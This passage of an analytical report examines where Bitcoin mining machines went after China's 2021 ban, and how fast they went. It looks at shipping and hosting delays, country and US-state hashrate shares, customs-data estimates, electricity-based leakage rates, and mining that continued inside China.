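| Sea freight | $6 to $13 |
| Air freight | $130 to $260 |
| Share of a new North American site, at Bitmain's price | $1,200 |
| Six months of lost revenue, at the mid-July rate | $2,900 |
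| US tariff on a new $12,000 machine | $3,000 |

Restarting machines takes days once a site is ready. BIT Mining, a different company from Bit Digital, agreed in May to invest in a planned 100-megawatt site in Kazakhstan, at a price of $9.33 million for an 80% stake, according to ChartExchange. Its first 320 machines had arrived in the country by 21 June, and it expected them to be running by 27 June, according to The Block's *Publicly-listed Chinese mining firm has already sent bitcoin miners to Kazakhstan*. It planned to send another 2,600 to the same site by 1 July.

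Smaller owners without foreign partners started later. Duan and Cheng describe a village in southern China whose residents had pooled their money to run 100,000 machines in Xinjiang. After the ban, a clan elder looked for a service company to move the machines abroad. The first 1,000 were due to sail for North America in mid-September, three months after Xinjiang's order, and the other 99,000 would follow only if that shipment went well.

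The wait for power is also why forecasts based on transport were too optimistic. Ibañez and colleagues discuss an earlier study that predicted where Chinese miners would go from electricity prices and the time and cost of shipping. In its freight schedules, shipping from China took at most 55 days. But Bit Digital's last machines reached North America 149 days after it stopped mining, and most of its fleet was still off after nine months. Evenson's June 2021 estimate of "a year-long process" was much closer.

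### Which machines brought the hashrate back

The network gained about 77 EH/s between July and early December 2021. Ibañez and colleagues expect a network to recover after a ban even if manufacturers can't supply many new machines, because miners can move the idle ones. Bit Digital moved its machines, but most of them were not yet mining when the network recovered, which weakens that argument. But its whole fleet at the end of 2021 came to only 1.6 EH/s, about 2% of what the network had lost, which is too little to tell whether its delay was typical. Companies that went to Kazakhstan may have restarted much sooner.

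New machines account for part of the recovery, and some of them would have come without any ban. In late May 2021 the American company Marathon had a deal to house about 73,000 machines in Texas. It expected all its machines to be running by the end of March 2022, with a total of 10.37 EH/s. Blockworks' *China Mining Exodus Seen as Positive for Bitcoin* links the deal to the exodus because of its timing, but concedes that nobody knew whether the machines had ever been in China. The ban also prompted new purchases. Duan and Cheng report that four overseas companies bought 31,000 machines between July and early September, and that a factory owner in Maryland ordered hundreds after hearing the news.

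New machines also made better use of scarce power. In October 2021, Bit Digital ordered 10,000 machines for about $65 million and expected them to add 1 EH/s. That is 100 terahashes per second each, compared with 58 for the machines it already owned. When rack space is limited, hosts and owners can get much more hashrate by installing new machines and leaving old ones in storage. But by late April 2022, Bit Digital had received only 2,515 of the 10,000.

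Bitcoin's price also helped the recovery, but only from late July. Ostroff and Yu report that miners together earned more than $70 million a day at the peak in April. Even spread over the 180 EH/s of mid-May, that is $0.39 a day per terahash per second. In mid-July the rate was $0.28, although nearly half the competition had gone, because the fall in Bitcoin's price had more than cancelled out the gain from the ban. By 22 August, the price was within a quarter of its April high and more than 50% above its mid-July level, which made mining much more attractive everywhere. Some of the growth that autumn would therefore have happened even if no Chinese miner had moved.

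Machines in China may also have contributed to the recovery. Cambridge's map shows 30 EH/s there in September 2021, after two months at zero. Machines that had kept running behind foreign internet addresses don't count towards the recovery, because they never went offline. Only machines that owners had switched off and then secretly restarted do, and they could account for anything from almost none to most of the 30 EH/s.

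## Where the machines went

The United States gained far more hashrate than any other country after China's ban. Kazakhstan's gains came early and then slowed. Russia probably had less hashrate in January 2022 than before the ban.

The shares in the table come from Rauchs and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The April hashrates are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying each share by a network total between 149 EH/s (the figure used for the map in January 2021) and 179 EH/s (the mid-May peak).

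| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.8% (25–30 EH/s) | 35.4% (42.7 EH/s) | 37.84% (71.0 EH/s) |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% (12–15 EH/s) | 18.1% (21.9 EH/s) | 13.22% (24.8 EH/s) |
| Russia | 6.8% (10–12 EH/s) | 11.2% (13.6 EH/s) | 4.66% (8.7 EH/s) |
| China | 46% (69–82 EH/s) | 0% | 21.11% (39.6 EH/s) |

Canada's hashrate stayed at about 12 EH/s from August to January. Over the same months, Iran's fell from 3.75 to 0.23 EH/s, and its share of global hashrate fell from 3.11% to 0.12%.

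The August column probably overstates the receiving countries' shares because some Chinese machines were counted in the wrong country. January is a better guide, but its US share could be too high. ViaBTC, one of Cambridge's four partner pools, supplied data only until November, so Foundry, the American pool, probably counted for more in the sample after that.

The map also can't show where a machine came from. The United States gained 41 to 46 EH/s between April and January, some of it from machines moved out of Chinese mines and some from new machines. One small company sent its machines to the United States and Canada, its co-founder told Forkast. Other owners sold their equipment at a discount and left the industry, according to Fortune (2021).

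### Georgia, Texas and Kentucky

Cambridge's first state-level map of US mining, for 31 December 2021, puts 30.76% of the country's hashrate in Georgia, 11.22% in Texas and 10.93% in Kentucky. New York had 9.77%, California 7.9%, North Carolina 4.7% and Washington 4.1%. If the same split held in January 2022, Georgia had about 22 EH/s, nearly as much as Kazakhstan.

The map covers a single date, so it can't show which states grew after the ban. California's figure is doubtful because George and colleagues found no press reports of large mines there and suspect that some of the hashrate belongs to proxy servers.

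Cambridge suggests that cheap electricity, available hosting capacity and favourable laws drew miners to the leading states. The legal explanation is weak for Georgia, because the bill that Cambridge cites dates from February 2022, after miners had installed their machines there.

### What customs records add

Chinese exports of mining equipment might have risen in 2021 without any ban, because bitcoin was expensive and trade was recovering from the pandemic. George and colleagues try to remove these influences with a method called a triple difference. It compares exports before and after May 2021, exports of mining equipment with exports of similar goods such as scanners and keyboards, and exports to countries that already had a lot of mining with exports to other countries. The mining countries are the United States, Kazakhstan, Russia, Canada, Malaysia and Iran.

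effect of the ban = (rise in mining equipment − rise in similar goods, to mining countries) − (the same gap, to other countries)

The first bracket removes anything that affects all these exports to a country, such as a trade dispute. Subtracting the second bracket removes anything that affects mining equipment everywhere, such as the bitcoin price. The data cover 18 products and 52 destinations from January 2019 to July 2023. Two of the products are mining equipment, namely complete machines and the hashboards that hold their chips.

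George and colleagues use a simpler comparison for American imports, between mining machines and 45 other products from the same industry. They then run a triple difference on imports by state, with five mining states (Texas, Georgia, New York, Kentucky and California) in place of the mining countries.

| Trade in mining equipment | Monthly value before the ban | Estimated monthly increase | Increase |
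|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese exports, average of six mining countries | $48.9m | $14.9m | 30% |
| Chinese exports to the United States | $230.6m | $33.8m | 15% |
| Chinese exports, average of the other five | $12.5m | $11.1m | 89% |
| US imports of mining machines, all origins | $356.3m | $209.0m | 58% |
| US imports of mining machines, from China only | $42.1m | $39.1m | 93% |
| Imports per mining state, all mining equipment | $143.7m | $46.4m | 32% |
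| Imports per mining state, machines only | $44.0m | $39.0m | 89% |

Within the United States, the equipment went mainly to states that already had mining. This result is clearer for complete machines than for hashboards, where the uncertainty is nearly as large as the estimated increase. The export and state figures are averages per customs code.

**American demand or Chinese disposal.** George and colleagues think the imports resulted from growing American demand, not just from Chinese owners getting rid of idle machines. Imports peaked several months after the ban, and they would probably have peaked sooner if owners had only been disposing of machines. China also directly supplied only $39 million of the extra $209 million a month, with the rest coming from other countries.

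Neither point is conclusive. Goods from other countries may be Chinese exports routed through those countries, as George and colleagues acknowledge. Komaromi and colleagues report that all major ASIC makers are in mainland China, and that about 32% of the mainland's exports of these machines go to Hong Kong, a re-export hub. A late peak is also consistent with used machines, since many owners had to wait for a site. Bit Digital's last machines reached North America only in November.

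Customs records don't separate new machines from old ones, but demand for new machines probably explains much of the increase in dollar value, because a new machine costs far more than an old one.

The estimates are in dollars, so higher prices can look like larger shipments, and the triple difference doesn't correct for this. It subtracts the same dollar amount from every destination, but a price rise adds more dollars where imports are already large. Komaromi and colleagues find that mining hardware became more expensive during the 2021 boom. A 15% price rise worldwide would have added about $35 million to China's monthly exports to the United States, as much as the estimated effect of the ban. The customs data therefore support the claim that equipment went to established mining places, but they are weak evidence for how much the ban sent there.

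### Kazakhstan in the two data sets

George and colleagues also compare Cambridge's hashrate data from before and after the ban. They estimate that the ban added 21.6 EH/s in the United States but an average of only 1.0 EH/s in each of the other five mining countries, and conclude that mining relocated mainly to the United States. This seems to conflict with the Cambridge map, where Kazakhstan's share more than doubled between April and August.

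The two results are compatible because the 1.0 EH/s is an average. Kazakhstan gained about 10 to 13 EH/s between April and January, but Russia and Iran lost hashrate during the autumn. The average is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to +6 EH/s per country.

The method also gives each country its own growth trend and counts only the change beyond it. Mining in Kazakhstan was already growing fast before the crackdown, so the calculation treats part of the later growth there as growth that would have happened anyway. That may be right, but it assumes the earlier boom would have continued at the same pace without the crackdown.

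The export figures also don't show that the machines went only to the United States. Exports to the other five countries rose by an estimated average of $11.1 million each, or about $55 million in total, which is more than the $33.8 million increase for the United States. The five-country estimate is uncertain, and a second method gives $7.9 million each, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But that uncertainty isn't evidence that little equipment went to those countries.

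Komaromi and colleagues rank countries by how much their imports of mining-related hardware grew between 2019 and 2021, relative to the size of their economies. Kazakhstan and neighbouring Kyrgyzstan are near the top, and Malaysia, Russia and Canada are in the top thirty. The ranking favours small economies and includes growth from before the ban, but it still fits the Cambridge map better than it fits the idea that Kazakhstan was unimportant. In dollar terms, the United States was far ahead, taking about a quarter of all exports of such hardware between 2018 and 2022.

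### Predicting destinations from existing shares

The simplest forecast spreads the banned hashrate over the remaining countries in proportion to their existing shares. Ibañez and colleagues prefer this "current proportion" method because miners' past choices reflect many local advantages that a model would miss, such as a cheap off-grid power source or a helpful regulator. The researchers acknowledge that the method may give too much weight to the present.

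China's experience offers a test. If China's share falls from 46% to some new level, every other country's share grows by the same factor:

predicted share = share before the ban × (100% − China's new share) ÷ (100% − 46%)

With China at 21.11% in January 2022, the factor is 78.89 ÷ 54, or 1.46.

| Country | April 2021 | Predicted for January 2022 | Actual | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
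| United States | 16.8% | 24.5% | 37.8% | +13.3 |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 12.0% | 13.2% | +1.2 |
| Russia | 6.8% | 9.9% | 4.7% | −5.3 |
| All others except China | 22.2% | 32.4% | 23.2% | −9.3 |

The method puts the first two countries in the right order and comes close for Kazakhstan, but it underestimates the American share by more than a third and gives Russia twice its actual share. The close match for Kazakhstan is partly luck, because the country's hashrate had peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October, before power shortages forced some miners to stop.

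The forecast looks more accurate for August. With China at zero, the factor is 1.85, and the predicted shares are 31.1% for the United States (actual 35.4%), 15.2% for Kazakhstan (actual 18.1%) and 12.6% for Russia (actual 11.2%). But the misplaced Chinese machines distort the August map, so the good fit is weak evidence for the forecast.

Recent growth might predict destinations better than existing shares. From September 2019 to April 2021, China's share fell by 29.5 points, while the United States gained 12.7 points and Kazakhstan 6.8. If each country had gained the same fraction of China's later 24.9-point loss, the United States would have reached 27.5% and Kazakhstan 13.9%. This estimate is only slightly closer to the actual US share, so growth before the ban explains a small part of the US lead.

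### Predicting destinations from power and freight

A second approach estimates where machines went based on how profitable each move would be. *Based on the Time-Spatial Power-Based Cryptocurrency Miner Driving Force Model* (Sang, Leng and colleagues, 2022) scores 70 countries on industrial electricity prices, shipping cost and shipping time, and gives higher-ranked countries a higher chance of receiving machines.

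Turkmenistan, Kazakhstan and Iran ranked near the top. Iran had the fourth-cheapest electricity of 126 countries and Kazakhstan the seventh-cheapest, and both have rail links to China. Among the established mining countries, Sang and colleagues expected Kazakhstan to grow fastest and the United States to add the most hashrate.

The paper used data up to late summer 2021, so later data are the fair test. Between August 2021 and January 2022, the United States did add the most hashrate of any country outside China, 28 EH/s, but it also grew much faster than Kazakhstan, by 66% against about 13%. Iran, which had nearly the cheapest power, lost almost all its measured hashrate.

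Ibañez and colleagues criticise the method for leaving out regulation and the supply of skilled workers, and for concentrating on moving existing machines. An ASIC lasts two to five years, so an owner soon has to buy replacements and can choose again where to put them, and the cost of shipping the old ones hardly matters.

Low power prices attract mining, but they leave much of its location unexplained. Komaromi and colleagues tested what drove surges in hardware imports across 45 countries. Moving from a hot country to a cool one had about twice the effect of moving from expensive to cheap electricity, and the effect of electricity prices was only weakly significant. Their full model, which included the bitcoin price, explained about 27% of the variation. The sample excluded Kazakhstan, Russia and Iran, the three countries where the cheap-power explanation most needed testing.

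### Why the United States gained more than predicted

A miner who has to wait for a site can easily lose more than cheaper power would save. At 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a machine that draws 3 kilowatts costs $3.24 a day. If the machine earns $16 a day, the mid-July 2021 rate for an average machine in Bit Digital's fleet, that leaves about $12.80. Power one cent per kilowatt-hour cheaper would save $263 a year, and the owner would lose that much by waiting three more weeks to plug the machine in.

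**Hosting sites.** Cambridge lists available hosting capacity among the possible reasons for the American lead. North American hosts were turning customers away in the summer of 2021, so the country's advantage was more likely that developers kept opening new sites than that existing ones had space. The 28 EH/s the United States added between August and January needed about 850 megawatts if the machines used 30 J/TH, or about 1,850 megawatts at the ratio of power to hashrate Bit Digital reported for its older fleet. Kazakhstan added only about 3 EH/s in those months.

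Miners must pay for new sites and machines long before they earn anything from them. Alexander Neumueller of Cambridge told Fox Business that the United States had the right mix of capital markets and access to energy, and pointed to the growth of its large listed miners, Riot and Mara (formerly Marathon). A listed company can raise money by selling shares, which is much harder for a small Chinese owner with a warehouse full of idle equipment. Neumueller was explaining the American lead in 2025, but the same advantage would have helped in 2021, when Marathon already had its Texas hosting deal.

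**Legal security and political risk.** Miners who had just lost their sites to one government had good reason to worry about the next. For the same machine, a second shutdown of six months would cost about $2,300 in lost margin. A one-in-eight chance of such a shutdown each year would cancel out the saving from power that is one cent per kilowatt-hour cheaper. Cambridge suggests that political risk kept miners out of Russia, based mainly on the central bank's open opposition to mining and its lobbying for a ban.

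The proposed ban and the invasion of Ukraine only loosely fit the timing of the fall in Russia's measured hashrate. Reports of the central bank's push for a ban date from 20 January 2022, when the hashrate had already been falling for months, and the invasion came after the data end. The other possible explanation is that the data assigned machines in China to the wrong country.

Iran is a clearer example of a country where cheap power failed to attract miners. George and colleagues list it among the countries that restricted mining after people blamed miners for blackouts. Some miners probably hid their location as a result, so fewer may have stopped than the fall in Iran's hash rate to 0.23 EH/s suggests. But an owner looking for a safe place to send machines from China had little reason to choose a country with blackouts and a mining ban of its own.

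## How much of the activity moved abroad

A ban in one country can increase the banned activity in others. Economists measure this with the leakage rate:

leakage rate = increase abroad caused by the ban ÷ decrease at home caused by the ban

The leakage rate is the share of the activity stopped by a ban that resumes abroad. In theory, it should be close to 100% for a mining ban. Electricity records suggest that the increase in mining in the United States alone offset about 40% of the decrease in China. The full leakage rate was probably higher, but the data are too rough to say by how much.

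### The theory of complete leakage

Because Bitcoin's payouts are fixed, miners elsewhere can profitably replace the machines that a ban switches off. Ibañez and colleagues therefore expect hashrate to return to its old level if the coin price and other conditions stay the same. Each unit of hashrate lost at home would then be replaced abroad, a leakage rate of 100%. Even if half the miners carried on in secret, the rate would still be 100%, because only the hashrate lost from the other half would need replacing.

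Ibañez and colleagues also compare mining with carbon leakage, in which climate rules push polluting industry abroad. Leakage tends to be high if foreign rivals compete hard, if buyers can't tell the products apart, and if producers can't pass higher costs on to customers. Mining meets all three conditions. In most industries, a shortage would raise the price and offset some of the regulated firms' losses. Miners can't create a shortage, because the software issues the same number of bitcoins regardless of how much mining takes place.

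The theory's weak point is its assumption that costs stay the same. Suppose China has 46 of the network's 100 units of hashrate and loses them all. If the extra machines abroad have to use worse sites, and the cost of running the last one rises by 10%, the same payout supports only 91 units. Mining abroad grows from 54 units to 91, replacing 37 of the 46 lost, a leakage rate of 80%.

The hashrate data are consistent with high leakage. By January 2022, the network's hashrate was about 188 EH/s, above its pre-ban peak of 179 EH/s. According to the mining map, hashrate outside China rose by 51 to 68 EH/s between April 2021 and January 2022, while China's fell by 29 to 43 EH/s. The increase abroad was therefore more than 100% of China's decline, but this ratio is not a leakage rate because some of the growth abroad would have happened without a ban.

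### Electricity use in China and the United States

George and colleagues use monthly electricity records from January 2018 to July 2023. The records cover China's four main mining provinces and its other 27 provinces, as well as five American mining states and the other 43 states on the mainland.

The calculation allows for the weather and for each region's seasonal pattern and long-run trend. It also removes the effect of anything that affected all regions in the same month, such as a change in the bitcoin price. The Chinese results barely change when it also controls for COVID-19 restrictions, night-time light (a rough measure of economic activity) or official warnings to nine provinces that were missing their energy targets.

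Electricity use fell by an estimated 1,170 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a month, or 5%, in each Chinese mining province. The total decrease across the four provinces was 4,679 GWh a month, about 0.59% of China's consumption. Use rose by 416 GWh a month, or 2.4%, in each American mining state. Commercial and industrial customers accounted for the whole increase, as one would expect if large mines caused it.

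George and colleagues then estimate both effects together and calculate the leakage rate:

(419 GWh × 5 states) ÷ (1,692 GWh × 4 provinces) = 31%

The same calculation for electricity from fossil fuels gives 37%.

Both percentages are too low because they treat 1,692 GWh as the fall in electricity use per Chinese mining province. In the joint calculation, that figure is the difference between the Chinese and American effects, so it also includes the rise of 419 GWh per American mining state. Subtracting that rise leaves a fall of 1,273 GWh per Chinese province, which is much closer to the separate estimate of 1,170. With this correction, the leakage rate is 41% for electricity use and 54% for fossil generation.

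| Calculation | Fall in China (GWh a month) | Rise in the US (GWh a month) | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint estimate, as published | 6,768 | 2,095 | 31% |
| Joint estimate, corrected | 5,092 | 2,095 | 41% |
| Separate estimates | 4,679 | 2,078 | 44% |
| Separate estimates, weighted comparison regions | 4,157 | 1,832 | 44% |
| Separate estimates, California not counted as a mining state | 4,679 | 1,252 | 27% |

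The weighted version gives more weight to comparison regions whose electricity use rose and fell with that of the mining regions before the ban. The last row matters because California probably didn't have much mining.

All these rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the American rise runs from about 140 to 690 GWh per state. Even if the Chinese fall were exactly 4,679 GWh, that interval would imply a leakage rate anywhere from 15% to 74%. The 95% interval for the Chinese fall also includes zero.

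### Sichuan and the other provinces

In Sichuan, estimated electricity use rose slightly after the ban, by a statistically insignificant 354 GWh a month. George and colleagues suggest that enforcement was lenient at first and that miners kept operating in secret, using off-grid power from the province's many small dams.

Off-grid power is only a partial explanation. If miners had switched from the grid to dams whose output was unrecorded, recorded electricity consumption should have fallen. It would have stayed level if they had always been off the grid or had secretly stayed on it.

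A lot of mining in Sichuan stopped in June 2021. But the estimate averages over 27 months, so returning miners or growing demand from other customers could have offset the initial drop.

The other provinces' results don't match the location of mining well either. Inner Mongolia has the largest estimated fall, 2,867 GWh a month, or a constant 3.9 gigawatts (GW). *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022) puts the whole network's demand at about 13 GW in May 2021. Inner Mongolia had about 8% of the network, so its Bitcoin miners needed only about 1 GW. Something else, possibly other energy limits, must have reduced electricity use there. The control for official warnings wouldn't account for such limits, because Inner Mongolia was not one of the nine provinces warned.

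Xinjiang's estimated fall of 0.6 GW after the ban seems too small. A blackout there in April 2021 took about 35% of the world's hashrate offline, which corresponds to more than 4 GW.

The estimated fall in China of 4,679 GWh a month may also be too high. According to de Vries and colleagues, pool data placed 44% of the network in China just before the crackdown. That is 5.7 GW, or about 4,200 GWh a month, which is less than the estimated fall. The map also shows roughly half of China's earlier hashrate still there in January 2022. If only half of the 4,200 GWh disappeared for good, the fall was about as large as the American rise, and leakage to the United States alone was close to 100%.

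Other coins could account for some of the gap. De Vries and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of cryptocurrency electricity use to Bitcoin, and provincial electricity records also include the electricity used for other coins.

### Comparing the American increase with hashrate

The American rise of 2,095 GWh a month equals a constant draw of 2.9 GW. Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, estimates that the network's machines used an average of 63.6 joules per terahash in 2021, or 63.6 megawatts per EH/s. At that efficiency, the 41 to 46 EH/s that the United States gained between April 2021 and January 2022 would need 2.6 to 2.9 GW.

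The two figures measure different things, so they are weaker confirmation than they appear. The hashrate gain includes growth that would have happened anyway. After removing earlier trends, George and colleagues attribute only 21.6 EH/s to the ban, an amount that needs 1.4 GW of power. Their electricity estimate also covers only five states and continues until July 2023, 18 months after the hashrate data end.

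The agreement does not hold at state level. The table uses each state's share of American hashrate at the end of 2021 and the national total for January 2022.

| State | Hashrate | Electricity needed at 63.6 J/TH (GWh a month) | Estimated rise after the ban (GWh a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 21.8 EH/s | 1,015 | 172 |
| Texas | 8.0 EH/s | 370 | 795 |
| Kentucky | 7.8 EH/s | 360 | 121 |
| New York | 6.9 EH/s | 322 | 234 |
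| California | 5.6 EH/s | 261 | 759 |
| All five | 50.1 EH/s | 2,328 | 2,081 |

Mining that arrived after January 2022 might explain the excess in Texas, but it is much less likely to explain the one in California, which contributes over a third of the estimated American increase. Georgia's estimate is less than a fifth of what its hashrate would require. The national total may be about right, but partly because errors in different states cancel out.

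### Why hashrate recovered when electricity use seems not to have

If the network is back at its old size, mining abroad must have grown by as much as mining in China shrank. But an electricity leakage rate of 44% implies a lasting drop in world consumption of about 2,600 GWh a month, or 3.6 GW. Several explanations could reconcile the two, and some have better evidence than others.

Electricity use understates how much mining moved abroad if operators switched to more efficient machines. A new machine that uses 30 J/TH needs 47% of the electricity an average 2021 machine needs for the same work. If such machines had replaced all the lost Chinese hashrate, leakage would be 100% measured by hashrate but 47% measured by electricity, which is close to the corrected estimates. *A deep dive into Bitcoin's environmental impact* (Neumueller, 2022) estimates that network hashrate grew by 75.8% between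 January 2021 and September 2022 while electricity use fell by 1.1%. The hosting shortage also encouraged the switch. In his 2023 article, Neumueller reports that even new machines sat in warehouses for lack of space, and infers that operators had already replaced their old ones.

But efficiency can't explain a lasting drop in consumption if the network's total electricity use also recovered, as model estimates suggest it did. Neumueller's revised figures are 89.0 terawatt-hours for 2021 and 95.5 for 2022. Stoll, Klaaßen and colleagues (2023) put demand at 15.4 GW in March 2023, more than the 13 GW that de Vries and colleagues give for May 2021. The theory predicts this recovery because miners can afford to run more machines when the machines become more efficient, so much of the saving goes into extra hashrate. These figures are not independent evidence, though, because the models calculate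 electricity use from hashrate and assumptions about which machines are running.

The published leakage rate of 44% covers only the United States. George and colleagues had no monthly consumption data for Kazakhstan, Russia or Iran, and their estimate for the other mining countries, Canada and Malaysia, is too imprecise to be useful. Kazakhstan clearly should be included. It gained about 10 to 13 EH/s between April 2021 and January 2022, which would need 465 to 605 GWh a month at the average efficiency. If the ban caused all of that gain, counting it would raise the leakage rate to between 54% and 57%. Ibañez and colleagues cite a 7.4% rise in Kazakhstan's total electricity use in the nine months after the ban.

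*Russia Crypto Mining Tax Revenues Lag Despite Rising Use* (2026), a news report, gives an energy ministry figure of 16 billion kilowatt-hours a year for Russian mining, or about 1,330 GWh a month, nearly two-thirds of the estimated American increase. This mining is harder to include because Russia's measured hashrate was lower in January 2022 than before the ban, so most of it probably came later and for other reasons.

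Mining that continued covertly in China helps explain why the network recovered, but it doesn't by itself explain low leakage, because it also makes the fall in China smaller. It distorts the leakage rate only if the electricity records miss it. Miners who moved from the grid to a private generator or a small dam would disappear from the records, but their hashrate would still count towards the network's total. The fall in China would then look too large and the leakage rate too low. Nobody has measured how much electricity these sources supplied.

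About 29% of American hashrate was outside the five mining states at the end of 2021, but George and colleagues use the other states as comparison regions and treat them as unaffected by the ban. Any mines that opened there are missing from the estimated American increase, and they also make the increase in the five mining states look smaller. At the average efficiency, mining in those other states used about 970 GWh a month, so the omission could be large.

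Comparing whole countries gives a very different estimate. George and colleagues compare the United States with countries that had little mining and find an increase of 8,034 GWh a month, which would put the leakage rate at 172%. That increase is equivalent to 11 GW, most of the mining network's worldwide demand, so it must include a lot besides mining. George and colleagues call it "quite large" and rely on the state comparison, which adjusts for weather.

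Ethereum mining also complicates the comparison because American electricity records include it. It ended in September 2022, although some of its GPU miners moved to other coins. This could have lowered the estimated American rise in the last ten months of the data without affecting Bitcoin's hashrate.

The evidence is strongest for two problems with the estimate, the missing countries and the choice of comparison regions. Correcting for Kazakhstan and the other American states would raise the leakage rate, while removing California would lower it. Probably more than half of the electricity use moved abroad, and possibly all of it.

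### Effects on carbon emissions

Moving the same mining to a dirtier grid can increase emissions, so carbon leakage can exceed 100%. De Vries and colleagues estimate that the renewable share of Bitcoin's electricity fell from 41.6% in 2020 to 25.1% in August 2021, as miners lost access to Chinese hydropower, and that emissions per kilowatt-hour rose by 17%. Their calculation relies on the August map, which wrongly showed no mining in China. For 2021 as a whole, Neumueller finds a smaller rise of 8%, from 491 to 532 grams per kilowatt-hour. Average grid figures may also overstate how clean mining in China had been. George and colleagues find that the ban reduced fossil generation there but not hydropower, while old coal plants in American mining states ran 1.8 hours a day longer. Ibañez and colleagues calculate that a future ban in Canada would raise the network's emissions by 5.6%, while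 one in Kazakhstan would cut them by 7.6%, assuming that all the banned mining relocates in proportion to each country's current hashrate.

### Leakage without a ban

A government can also push mining abroad by making electricity more expensive. The European Union's carbon price raises the cost of electricity by charging power stations for their emissions. The carbon price rose roughly tenfold between 2017 and 2023, while Russia had no economy-wide carbon price. *Does Carbon Pricing Displace Crypto-Mining Emissions?* (2026) tests whether the increase moved mining to Russia, using daily data from January 2019 to January 2026.

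The study tests whether power-station emissions respond more strongly to a rise in the bitcoin price when the European carbon price is also rising. In Russia they do, mainly on days when emissions growth is low. The study finds no reliable effect in the EU or the rest of the world. It presents the Russian result as a sign of leakage, but has no data on mining itself.

That interpretation goes well beyond the evidence. The study compares price and emissions changes on the same day, but moving machines to Russia takes weeks, so at most it could detect owners switching on machines already there. The main model explains less than 1% of the variation in emissions. The paper also reports that the effect was absent before March 2020, but the estimate for that period is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the later one.

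The paper was published before two important checks were done. The first excludes weekends and holidays, when markets were closed and the carbon price in the data could not change. The second tests for the same pattern in emissions from homes and transport, which mining should not affect. If the pattern appears there too, mining does not explain the Russian result.

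## Mining that continued inside China

Seven months after China shut its mines, Cambridge's last map still showed 21.11% of the Bitcoin network's computing power there. Later estimates put China's share between 11% and 15%, but the network had grown about fivefold by then. In late 2025, Chinese miners were running about 145 exahashes per second (EH/s), roughly twice as much as before the ban, though probably using less electricity.

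### China's hashrate since the ban

The first two rows of the table use Cambridge's shares. The estimate for the end of 2024 comes from *2024 Year in Review* (Farahani, Harper and colleagues, 2025), and the rest come from the quarterly updates by Philpot and Hashrate Index.

| Period | China's share | Hashrate | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the ban | 44–46% | 69–82 EH/s | 5.7 GW |
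| January 2022 | 21.11% | 39.6 EH/s | 2.5 GW |
| End of 2024 | 13.75% | 110 EH/s | 3.1 GW |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 13.8% | 125 EH/s | 3.5 GW |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s | 4.1 GW |
| First quarter of 2026 | 11.7% | 125 EH/s | 3.5 GW |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 12.0% | 120 EH/s | 3.4 GW |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s | 3.2 GW |

The power figures from 2024 on assume 28.2 J/TH, the average efficiency that Cambridge Judge Business School found among surveyed firms in June 2024. Machines in China may well be older and less efficient, but they would have had to average 39 J/TH for 145 EH/s to use as much power as the industry did before the ban. Chinese mining therefore probably used less electricity in 2025 than in early 2021.

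The hashrate figures are less precise than they look. China's 13.75% at the end of 2024 is exactly 110 divided by 800, and Russia's 15.625% is 125 divided by 800, so the decimals come from dividing round numbers. Farahani and colleagues say that the map mixes Luxor's own data with "best estimates".

The data firm CryptoQuant gave a higher estimate, putting 15 to 20% of the world's mining capacity in China, according to a Reuters report on the financial site GulfBase (2025). On a network of about 1,030 EH/s, that would be 155 to 205 EH/s. The report doesn't explain how CryptoQuant got its figure. Still, it is fairly safe to say that China was running more capacity than before the ban. Luxor's 145 EH/s would have to be 77% too high for the true figure to be no higher than the top of the pre-ban range.

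It is much less clear what happened between January 2022 and the end of 2024. Canaan, a large maker of mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, so Chinese miners may have bought few new machines just after the ban and many more later. A source told Reuters that the share passed 50% in the second quarter of 2025. But the share also rises when sales elsewhere fall, and Canaan says uncertainty over US tariffs disrupted its American sales in 2025. Some of the machines sold in China may also have ended up abroad.

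### Why mining persisted

In 2022, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance named off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites as main ways miners had carried on. By 2025 there were signs of much larger operations, mostly in Xinjiang. Several people in the machine trade told TheMinerMag that brokers were sending large batches of machines to mines there (*Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China*, 2025). A miner named Wang, who started mining in Xinjiang in late 2024, told Reuters that new projects were under construction.

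Wang's explanation was that much of Xinjiang's energy can't be transmitted to other regions. A power producer with no other buyer gains from selling to a miner at almost any price above its running costs. Sichuan's dam operators used to sell to miners in the wet season for the same reason, and the ban did not remove the surplus power that made such sales worthwhile.

Some local governments had their own reasons to tolerate mining. An anonymous source at a machine maker told Reuters that cash-strapped local governments had invested too much in data centres, which left a glut of electricity and computing capacity. An underused data centre already has the cooling and grid connection that miners who went to North America spent months waiting for. The claim comes from one source, so it is hard to say how much mining it accounts for.

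Enforcement was also uneven. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, attributes the surviving pockets of mining to favouritism towards people close to the Communist Party. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) describes officials tolerating mining in remote parts of Xinjiang as long as operators kept quiet. Neither account provides documentary evidence, but it is hard to see how mining on this scale could have continued without some local officials knowing.

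### Enforcement after the first shutdown

The orders of May and June 2021 came from individual provinces. On 24 September, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, published a notice banning new mining projects nationwide, issued jointly with the central bank and nine other authorities. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), the notice also made the ban a criterion in assessing local governments' energy saving. That gave local officials a reason to enforce a rule that could cost their area money.

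The NDRC later added mining to the "elimination" category of its national industry catalogue, as Huanqiu's *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿* reports. The category covers outdated processes and equipment that the government wants to phase out.

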